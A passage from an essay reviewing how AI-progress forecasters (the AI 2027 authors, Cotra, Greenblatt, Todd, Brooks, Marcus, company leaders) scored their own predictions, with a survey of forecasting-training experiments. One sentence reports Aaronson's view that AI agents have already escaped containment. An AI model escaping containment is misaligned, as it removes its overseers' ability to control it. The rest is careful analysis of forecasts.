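titotal also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model. They agreed, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July, citing corrections to the model and METR's first trial.

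In December 2025 the authors replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the most comparable version of the old one gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. They attribute the five years to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
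| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |

The old model assumed, without its authors realising it, that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast for good. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated uplift between the present and full automation, which explains about half of the difference between the two models' figures for that period.

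Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from the time horizon growing more slowly than they had predicted. Most of it came from revising their method, which they did more because they found faults in their reasoning than because of events. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the new model, although he intuitively felt that full coding automation was less than five years away.

He also said in advance what would change his mind. He would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. If good data on uplift appeared, he would re-estimate the model's settings and perhaps rebuild the model around uplift. Like Christiano's statement about the Olympiad, this lets outsiders check whether he revises his forecast as he said he would.

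AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. After METR revised its tests and measured new models, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. Of these number revisions, the new doubling times rest on measurements, while the lower requirement is a judgement that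 outsiders can't easily check.

### Adding uplift and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether a finite one would be enough. In August the authors therefore added two other ways of estimating its arrival, one based on uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. They average all three estimates, giving the most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo had said he would consider this kind of revision, though he had hoped for better data.

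In the simple version of the uplift method, the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus one, or the extra speed that AI provides. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

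| Uplift at the start | Basis | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 1.2x | Higher figure from METR's follow-up | 33 |
| 1.04x | Lower figure from METR's follow-up | 44 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because of the bias METR described. The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25x for one model and 4x for another seven months later, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. After adjusting for how advanced the second model was, the authors get a doubling time of about 3.5 months. They suspect that employees exaggerate, but argue that the trend can still be right if the exaggeration hasn't grown.

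METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt that. The developers in it believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x. If Anthropic's staff were equally mistaken in the first survey, AI was slowing them down then, and there was no extra speed to double. The staff were using much newer tools, so they may well have been right, but even a small error in the starting figure makes a large difference to the growth rate. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's choice of five months allows for some of this, as he partly deferred to colleagues who thought the doubling time was longer.

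Readers were more sceptical of the revenue method, since a company can sell more of its product without getting closer to AI that works without human coders. The authors accept that other things drive revenue, and assume that revenue growth will slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is a weak reason, because the same people chose the settings for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings.

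### Checking the grades

The authors disclosed more about their grading than most forecasters do, so readers can check their choices. They handled the faulty graph well by reporting both paces. The 0.66x pace is the fairer grade for the published forecast, because the graph is what the public saw. The 1.04x pace is a grade for the model, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust its approach to time horizons.

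Their treatment of uplift is also sound, though perhaps harsh. The authors measured progress from the scenario's original starting point, which gave a pace of only 17% in the first grading. They are right that this figure is a misleading description of how fast uplift grew. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.5x in 2025, and that it really rose from 1.1x to 1.3x. Uplift would have grown by exactly the predicted amount, but their method would show no progress. Still, they were right to count the error, because a lower starting point delays every later milestone. In the example, the extra speed starts at a third of the assumed level (0.1x instead of 0.3x), and if it doubles every five months, it takes eight months to reach that level.

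The August grading is harder to compare with the first, because the authors removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing them is reasonable when updating a forecast, since old results are weak evidence of the current pace, but it makes the grading a poor record of accuracy because it drops the SWE-bench prediction, one of the clearest misses. The effect on the total isn't obvious, because many of the computing predictions had been on pace. But some of the rise from 0.65x to between 0.7x and 0.9x may come from the change in what they counted. The authors could have shown how much by also publishing a figure for the original list.

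Their comments on public salience are the most likely to make the forecast look better than it was. They wrote that AI "does seem much more salient today than it was a year ago", and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They might be right, but they raised the problem only after the measure had given an unfavorable result. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the chosen survey over the authors' impressions. A better argument for leaving salience out is that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That would justify excluding salience from an estimate of AI's pace, but not from a grade for the whole scenario.

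The grades for the story are also lenient in places. In the scenario, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. The authors put the gap at seven months in one version of the August post and four in another, and called the prediction basically right in both. A reader of the first grading noticed that the authors' graph gave the fictional model Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No public model could manage more than two hours at the time, yet the authors marked most of the statements about Agent-1 as correct. They did point out that some of these statements were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025.

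A change in August could make future misses easier to excuse. The authors now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays from causes such as government intervention. The new wording is clearer, because they hadn't previously agreed on whether their dates allowed for such delays. But if an Automated Coder comes late, they could say that AI developed more slowly than was feasible. They can prevent this by stating in advance which events would count as a slowdown and how many months of delay each would excuse.

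The pace multiplier also can't test the scenario's most important claim, that AI research will accelerate abruptly in early 2027. Until then the scenario mostly continues existing trends, so someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, could have made similar predictions for 2025 and 2026. Short-term results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise couldn't separate the worried forecasters from the calm ones. Lifland expects some useful evidence before the acceleration is due, but worries that people won't update on it because none of it will be conclusive.

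More predictions come due at the end of 2026, when *AI 2027* has the leading company at $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, with a 1.9x uplift in AI software research. The 80% time horizon has two targets, because a path that keeps to the scenario's dates reaches about three working weeks by then in the original model and about a year in the newer one. A reader asked which one was the prediction. The authors published the original model with *AI 2027*, so its target is the fairer test, and the grade will mean more if they commit to that target before they see the result.

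## Individual forecasters who graded themselves in public

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model gave dates decades away, but she has also made forecasts for single years, which can be checked soon enough to show whether a correction worked. In December 2024 she answered the AI Digest survey, which asked for forecasts for the end of 2025. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added forecasts for 2026.

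### Cotra and the seven-year trend

Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey. The main exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3's jump from 2% to 24% about a week after she answered. Her worst forecast was for the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She predicted $17 billion, and the result was about $30.5 billion. Her forecast was close to the group median of $16 billion given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

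She had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to the $17 billion she forecast. At first she thought this was an excuse, one that would have turned her worst forecast into one of her best. She dropped it when she realised that she must have reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading made no difference. She kept a smaller excuse, that the starting figure was too low.

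For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and her reasoning implies a forecast of about $150 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Her median will probably be too low for a second year, though the result may well fall inside her range.

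Ajeya Cotra gave up on her January software forecast within two months. She had expected the record 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In February METR, where she now works, measured Claude Opus 4.6 and put its time horizon at about 12 hours after correcting a bug. In March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

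The error she named was a rule of thumb, "two doublings a year", which came from seven years of data. It turned five hours into 20, and she added four more because progress might have sped up. She had not worked out what the faster trends implied:

| Trend | Doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
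| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that she should have used the previous year to forecast the next one. Her new guess fits that rule, since going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December means doubling about every three and a half months. Readers can apply this change in method to other forecasts.

The measurement that prompted it was weak. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range included both the roughly 7 hours that the seven-year trend predicted for February, starting from the previous record in November, and the roughly 9 hours that the 2025 trend predicted. Cotra acknowledged the noise and also relied on other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. The January forecast also doesn't resolve until 31 December 2026. METR needed new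 tasks to measure horizons this long, and an AI system's results can change a lot with the mix of tasks, so the official record could still end the year nearer 24 hours than 100.

Forecasters can also err by relying on the latest year. Epoch AI's analyst overestimated progress on FrontierMath because he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump, while Jacob Steinhardt did well on MATH by assuming that the recent pace would slow. Cotra's first review could have misled her, because she had just found most of her benchmark forecasts too high and might have lowered the next ones.

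Her January post also listed tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would or would not be able to do by the end of the year. She expected it to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. She also expected that it would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. About one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail, so this miss isn't a sign of poor calibration, but she again expected too little of AI.

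### Greenblatt's second surprise

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had relied on the same seven-year trend. In the autumn of 2025, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he took it to imply a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. At the time, he thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By March 2026 he had raised this to about 26%.

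He explains the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above his expectations. He didn't think this alone justified much of a change, because some models will be large jumps even if the average pace of progress stays the same. After a lucky jump, the next model should usually be closer to the old trend, but Opus 4.6 beat his expectations even after he had taken the earlier models into account.

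Greenblatt also revised his estimate for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. Companies can train models more effectively on tasks whose results are easy to check. The AI can also write and run its own tests and keep repairing its work until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He says he had not properly accounted for the fact that easy checking helps in both ways.

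His own experiments fit this explanation. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, where good ideas mattered more, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt doesn't say what the tasks were, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

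His diagnosis explains the size of each revision. He changed his forecasts for easily checked software the most, and now expects time horizons of years to decades there by the end of 2026. He changed his forecast for automating AI research much less, because most of that research needs judgement or expensive experiments, and he thinks AI's judgement is improving more slowly. If he had simply become more excited about AI, he would probably have raised both forecasts by similar amounts.

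He adds that his dates would have moved earlier even if this acceleration had begun exactly when he expected. His forecast had included scenarios in which it began much later, and an on-time start would have ruled those out. A forecaster who moves a date earlier is therefore not always admitting an error.

### Todd's two faults

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published an article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, which included rough figures for the end of 2026. He joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that August. In October 2026, he judged about three of the article's figures on track and three or four too slow, and he also scored his formal forecasts.

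| Question | Forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Seemed on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high, but within his range |
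| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | 7% | Solved in September 2026 |

The panel's 33% result on LiveCodeBench Pro was for the hardest problems only. Todd counts three forecasts within his ranges and two misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. He calls the Millennium forecast, a further miss, "woefully off".

He blames two faults. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Cotra did something similar when she raised 20 hours to 24. A middle number can be a reasonable median, but the range has to cover both trends. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two trends are equally likely, and the fast one implies 43 hours. If the fast trend holds, the result has about an even chance of exceeding 43 hours, so the forecaster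 should give roughly a 25% chance to anything higher. Cotra gave only a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours, and she later wrote that her 80th percentile was the number that most needed raising.

Todd's second mistake was reading benchmark scores on a linear scale. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he would have expected a score of 10% to reach about 12%, but the equivalent step is a doubling, to 20%. The best FrontierMath score was 19% when he joined the panel. One doubling would have taken it to 38%, already above his forecast for the end of 2026, and that doubling took only a few months. The doubling rule doesn't work for high scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

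Todd says he had corrected both faults by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is plausible, but the best evidence he gives is the forecast of a six-hour time horizon, whose target date hadn't arrived when he wrote. The two faults explain only part of the Millennium error. He had also mistakenly expected AI to show a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas, and better extrapolation wouldn't have fixed that belief.

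### An investor's sixty-nine forecasts

Nathan Benaich has a longer record than Cotra and Todd, who have scored forecasts for only a couple of years. Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, has published predictions in the annual State of AI Report (2026) since 2018. Each edition contains up to about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the following edition marks every prediction as a hit, a miss or a partial and briefly explains why. A partial means the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The rules forbid changing a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revising a verdict.

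Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if only hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials. In the authors' breakdown of predictions made up to 2024, scores with half credit were highest on industry (75%) and lowest on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so their low scores could be due to luck, but the investment predictions came from an investor and still scored no better than those on most other subjects.

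These percentages don't measure calibration, because the predictions were made without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening and terrible if each had an 80% chance. The authors say that most of their predictions were unlikely to come true, and that it is easy to score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They are right about the second point, but readers have no independent measure of how unlikely each event was.

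The authors also gave partial credit much more often in their latest grades. They graded their ten predictions for 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses, but had given only eight partials to the previous 59 predictions. At that earlier rate, five or more partials out of ten would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The authors may have made vaguer predictions or become more lenient about giving partial credit. They grade the predictions themselves, and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion.

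They draw three lessons from the misses. First, many predictions were early. In 2018, for instance, they expected the US–China trade war to explicitly include access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms within a year, and chips became central to American export controls by 2022. Second, they underestimated how long a good story can keep investors putting in money, as with humanoid robots. Third, they sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company.

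The first lesson resembles the "right, but early" defence, but the authors still count these predictions as misses and argue that predictions with a one-year deadline should be marked down for being early. The lessons have had no obvious effect on later forecasts. With half credit, the yearly scores from 2018 to 2025 were 44%, 75%, 69%, 50%, 61%, 60%, 60% and 45%, which shows no upward trend, though each year has at most ten predictions and their difficulty may have changed.

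### Two sceptics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic".

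That is believable for robots. By 2026 nobody had shown a machine that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, although Brooks had thought a laboratory demonstration possible from 2025. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who expects slow progress is marked correct whether the event comes on time, decades late or never. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions before their dates. He counted six of them, all "no earlier than" predictions, as correct. The seventh, that tourists would make suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, failed.

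Brooks marks himself more generously on large language models (LLMs). In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas that researchers had already published. He counts LLMs as that next big thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work shows.

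Brooks's most disputable grade concerns driverless taxis. He predicted that no service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and Waymo already seems to do so. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, in which something looks like what he said would take longer but differs from what companies had promised. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help, and he points to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo explained that the cars had been asking for confirmation faster than people could respond. The incident is evidence for his distinction that doesn't depend on the failed prediction.

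However, he doesn't apply the distinction consistently. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers for that prediction, and it still holds, because Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026. If he also used this looser definition for his 2032 prediction, it would probably fail. He is open about both choices, so readers can see the inconsistency.

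The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, also publishes yearly reviews. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If high confidence meant about 95%, that is what good calibration would produce. But some of the results he lists are matters of opinion, such as GPT-5 being "underwhelming", and others are that something very ambitious didn't happen within a year. He expected to do less well in 2026 because he thought researchers had become more open to new ideas, which might lead to real progress.

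According to Todd, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". When OpenAI released a large set of new results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever". In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but credited much of it to Alpöge's guidance, the proof language Lean and Lean's large library of checked mathematics. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not carry over to much else. He did not return to Schmidt's forecast there.

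Marcus's explanation predates the result. He cites his 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. He and Greenblatt both think AI does best where answers are easy to check, but Greenblatt used the idea to change his forecasts, while Marcus used it to explain why the result needn't change expectations for other fields. Marcus could turn his explanation into a forecast by naming a task that nobody can check automatically and giving a probability that AI will still fail at it in, say, two years.

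In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many researchers said the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both have happened, so he has changed his view, and he criticises people who name a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. However, his account of what people used to say relies on memory, and memories of old forecasts are unreliable.

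### Two company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that within a year it might be "writing essentially all of the code". Greenblatt concluded in a piece published by Redwood Research that autumn that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. In October 2025 Amodei said it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies that worked with it. This is a narrower claim than his forecast, which was about code in general.

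The share of code written by AI was also a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that its AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they kept. So a forecast can come true without the large effect on work that listeners would expect.

Anthropic made a bigger forecast the same month, that "powerful AI" matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most fields would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance and complained that Anthropic had made almost no earlier predictions by which to judge it. He drew up a timeline that would fit the forecast, in which AI could usually complete huge, easily checked programming projects, such as rewriting a compiler, by about October or November 2026. By March 2026 AI agents were already doing some work of this kind, though not to the standard he had specified. He thinks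 the forecast will have clearly failed if AI can't automate AI research by July 2027.

Elon Musk's forecasts are easier to grade. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk quietly pushed back the date and didn't respond to a million-dollar bet on either forecast. The second target leaves out physical work but requires superhuman ability at everything else. Both forecasts, however, put success at the end of the following year, and Musk didn't explain why the old one failed when he made the new one.

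Company leaders can also underestimate progress. Marcus quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but now thought it might happen.

Todd thinks leaders as a group were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He says someone would have "done pretty well" by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year is much smaller than the surveyed AI researchers' error of nearly three decades on the Millennium Prize question.

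The rule is very forgiving, though, especially for longer forecasts. Allowing three times the stated wait would give Amodei's 90% forecast until September 2026 and Musk's 2024 forecast until the spring of 2029. Todd offers the rule only for six-month forecasts, and it shouldn't be applied to much longer ones. He also tested it on a period of unusually fast progress, when people who always predict fast progress were bound to look good. Marcus notes that Musk spent the previous decade making overoptimistic forecasts about driverless cars.

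*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, reports a much worse record for leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Amodei's on code, Musk's for 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The forecasts were chosen as the "loudest", so they are likely to be the most extreme. Any late event also counts as a miss, whereas Todd's rule treats one that arrives a few months late as nearly right. Both verdicts can be accurate, but the ledger's is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether leaders keep to their dates, and Todd's to one who wants to know roughly how long to wait.

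### The Olympiad disagreement

Leaders and sceptics are hard to compare because they rarely put probabilities on the same event. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky's minimum was twice Christiano's forecast, but gold was unlikely on either number, so the result was surprising on both.

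Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad through 2025. If the two men had judged their forecasts by that problem instead of the medal, Christiano would have come out slightly ahead, because the winning systems all failed it in 2025. A year later, when there were several perfect scores, he would have lost on either question. Forecasting several related results and weighing them together is the best protection against a verdict that depends on which question was chosen.

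The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to use for comparing forecasters than the Olympiad result, for which both sides had recorded their probabilities four years in advance. Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, after the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerous AI, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That may be a fair criticism of the forecasters, but to judge how far the proof should move anyone from their view to his, a reader would need to know what probability he had given to a proof by 2026.

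### Who publishes a self-assessment

Most people who forecast AI progress never review their forecasts in public. Those who do have usually kept a record, expect readers to care about it, and can risk looking foolish. They probably learn more from their misses than other forecasters do, so their corrections are a poor guide to how a typical AI researcher or executive behaves. Outsiders did most of the grading of Amodei's and Musk's forecasts.

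Cotra, Greenblatt and Todd all gave too much weight to an older, slower trend, but their errors are not fully independent. Cotra and Greenblatt took the trend from the same METR graph, and Greenblatt thanks Cotra for comments on his post about Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of a mistake common in one circle than of three people separately finding the same fault.

The timing of reviews creates another bias. Cotra's March post and Greenblatt's both followed the release of a model that beat their expectations. Forecasters have an obvious occasion to write when a new model does surprisingly well, but not when an expected advance fails to appear. Reviews prompted by surprises will therefore contain too many underestimates of AI, especially in a year of fast progress. Brooks and the State of AI Report avoid this by reviewing their predictions every year. Cotra's January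 review was also scheduled, and in it she found that most of her benchmark forecasts had been too high.

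## Experiments on training, feedback and debate

Cotra, Greenblatt and Todd each named a fault in their forecasting and tried to correct it. We can't tell from their reviews how much the corrections helped, because nobody knows what they would have forecast otherwise. Experimenters can measure a technique's effect by teaching it to randomly chosen forecasters and comparing them with the rest. Most of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics, held from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed, and Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters.

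### Training, teamwork and grouping the best

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly divided 1,593 people into nine groups. Three groups had no training. Three had a lesson in probability, lasting about 45 minutes, in which they were taught to look for similar past events, average several estimates, extend trends and beware of overconfidence. The other three had a lesson in imagining scenarios. Within each set of three, people in one group worked alone, those in another worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and those in the third worked in online teams of up to 25. In the second year, the researchers repeated the most successful treatments.

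The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks of each question. The scores use Brier's original formula, under which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Group | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
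| Teams of superforecasters | – | 0.19 |

Probability training lowered the scores of people forecasting alone by 8% to 10%, and working in a team lowered scores by about 18% (lower is better). Seeing other people's forecasts without being able to discuss them helped less than teamwork, and scenario training helped less than probability training. The benefit of training was less consistent in the second year, when it was clear only in the middle of the period a question was open. However, some of the "untrained" forecasters that year had received scenario training the year before.

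The superforecasters' result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The researchers put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. If luck had helped them to the top, their scores should have slipped in the second year, but they didn't. The same thing happened a year later, as Mellers et al. (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. But no equally good forecasters were left in ordinary teams for comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of grouping the superforecasters from their existing skill. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

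*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers all four years and finds that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. However, a comparison from the fourth year found no benefit when researchers averaged each group's forecasts before scoring them (0.277 for the trained group and 0.269 for the untrained group). Averaging already cancels many individual errors, so training may matter most to people who forecast alone, as most people who publish dates for AI do.

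### Rewarding accuracy or good habits

That comparison comes from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment on what forecasters should be held accountable for. The researchers trained 1,850 people for 90 minutes and randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability over ten months and up to 137 questions.

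The first group was accountable only for accuracy and received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The second group was accountable for its forecasting process and received a monthly mark out of 100. Half of the mark depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and following links to relevant news. The other half depended on ratings of each written explanation by about eleven other forecasters. The third group was equally accountable for accuracy and process.

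| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The difference between the first group and the second was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and smaller still for individuals, at about 5% of a typical score. Individuals in the two groups did equally well on the early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on the later ones, which suggests that they were learning something from their results that the guidelines didn't contain.

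In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended techniques more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Careful forecasters may both follow guidelines and forecast well, in which case paying everyone to follow guidelines won't make them careful. The process group wrote more useful explanations, however. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the accuracy group's, and 85% of all such changes were improvements. Publishing detailed reasoning may therefore help readers more than publishing only a score, even if the score does more to improve the forecaster's own accuracy.

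The evidence on the effect of giving no feedback is weaker. On a separate website, the average forecast scored 0.411 in a group that received neither scores nor comments and 0.282 in a group held accountable for accuracy, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. But the first group had also received no training, and Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups weren't well matched.

*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgement on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse.

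### Frequent, small revisions

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 members of the Good Judgment Project and found that how often people updated was one of the predictors of their accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that accurate forecasters tend to change their forecasts often and by small amounts. People who changed their forecast when they returned to a question, instead of confirming it, were also more likely to improve over time.

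Forecasts need updating partly because an event becomes less likely to happen before a deadline as time passes without it. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next four months and is equally likely at any time. If two months pass without it, the chance should be about 11%, and after three months about 5%. A forecaster who never updates is wrong by a little more each week. Mellers and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to a lack of updating. In the first fifth of a question's life, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

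Sensible revisions can still worsen a forecaster's score on a given question. In September 2011, the organisers asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, respectively, would have given about the same scores.

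Small revisions correlate with accuracy, but this may be partly because someone whose first forecast is good has little to correct. The correlation doesn't justify making only a small revision after every surprise, since a single result as unexpected as the slow model's miss can warrant a large one.

### Scores that don't wait for the outcome

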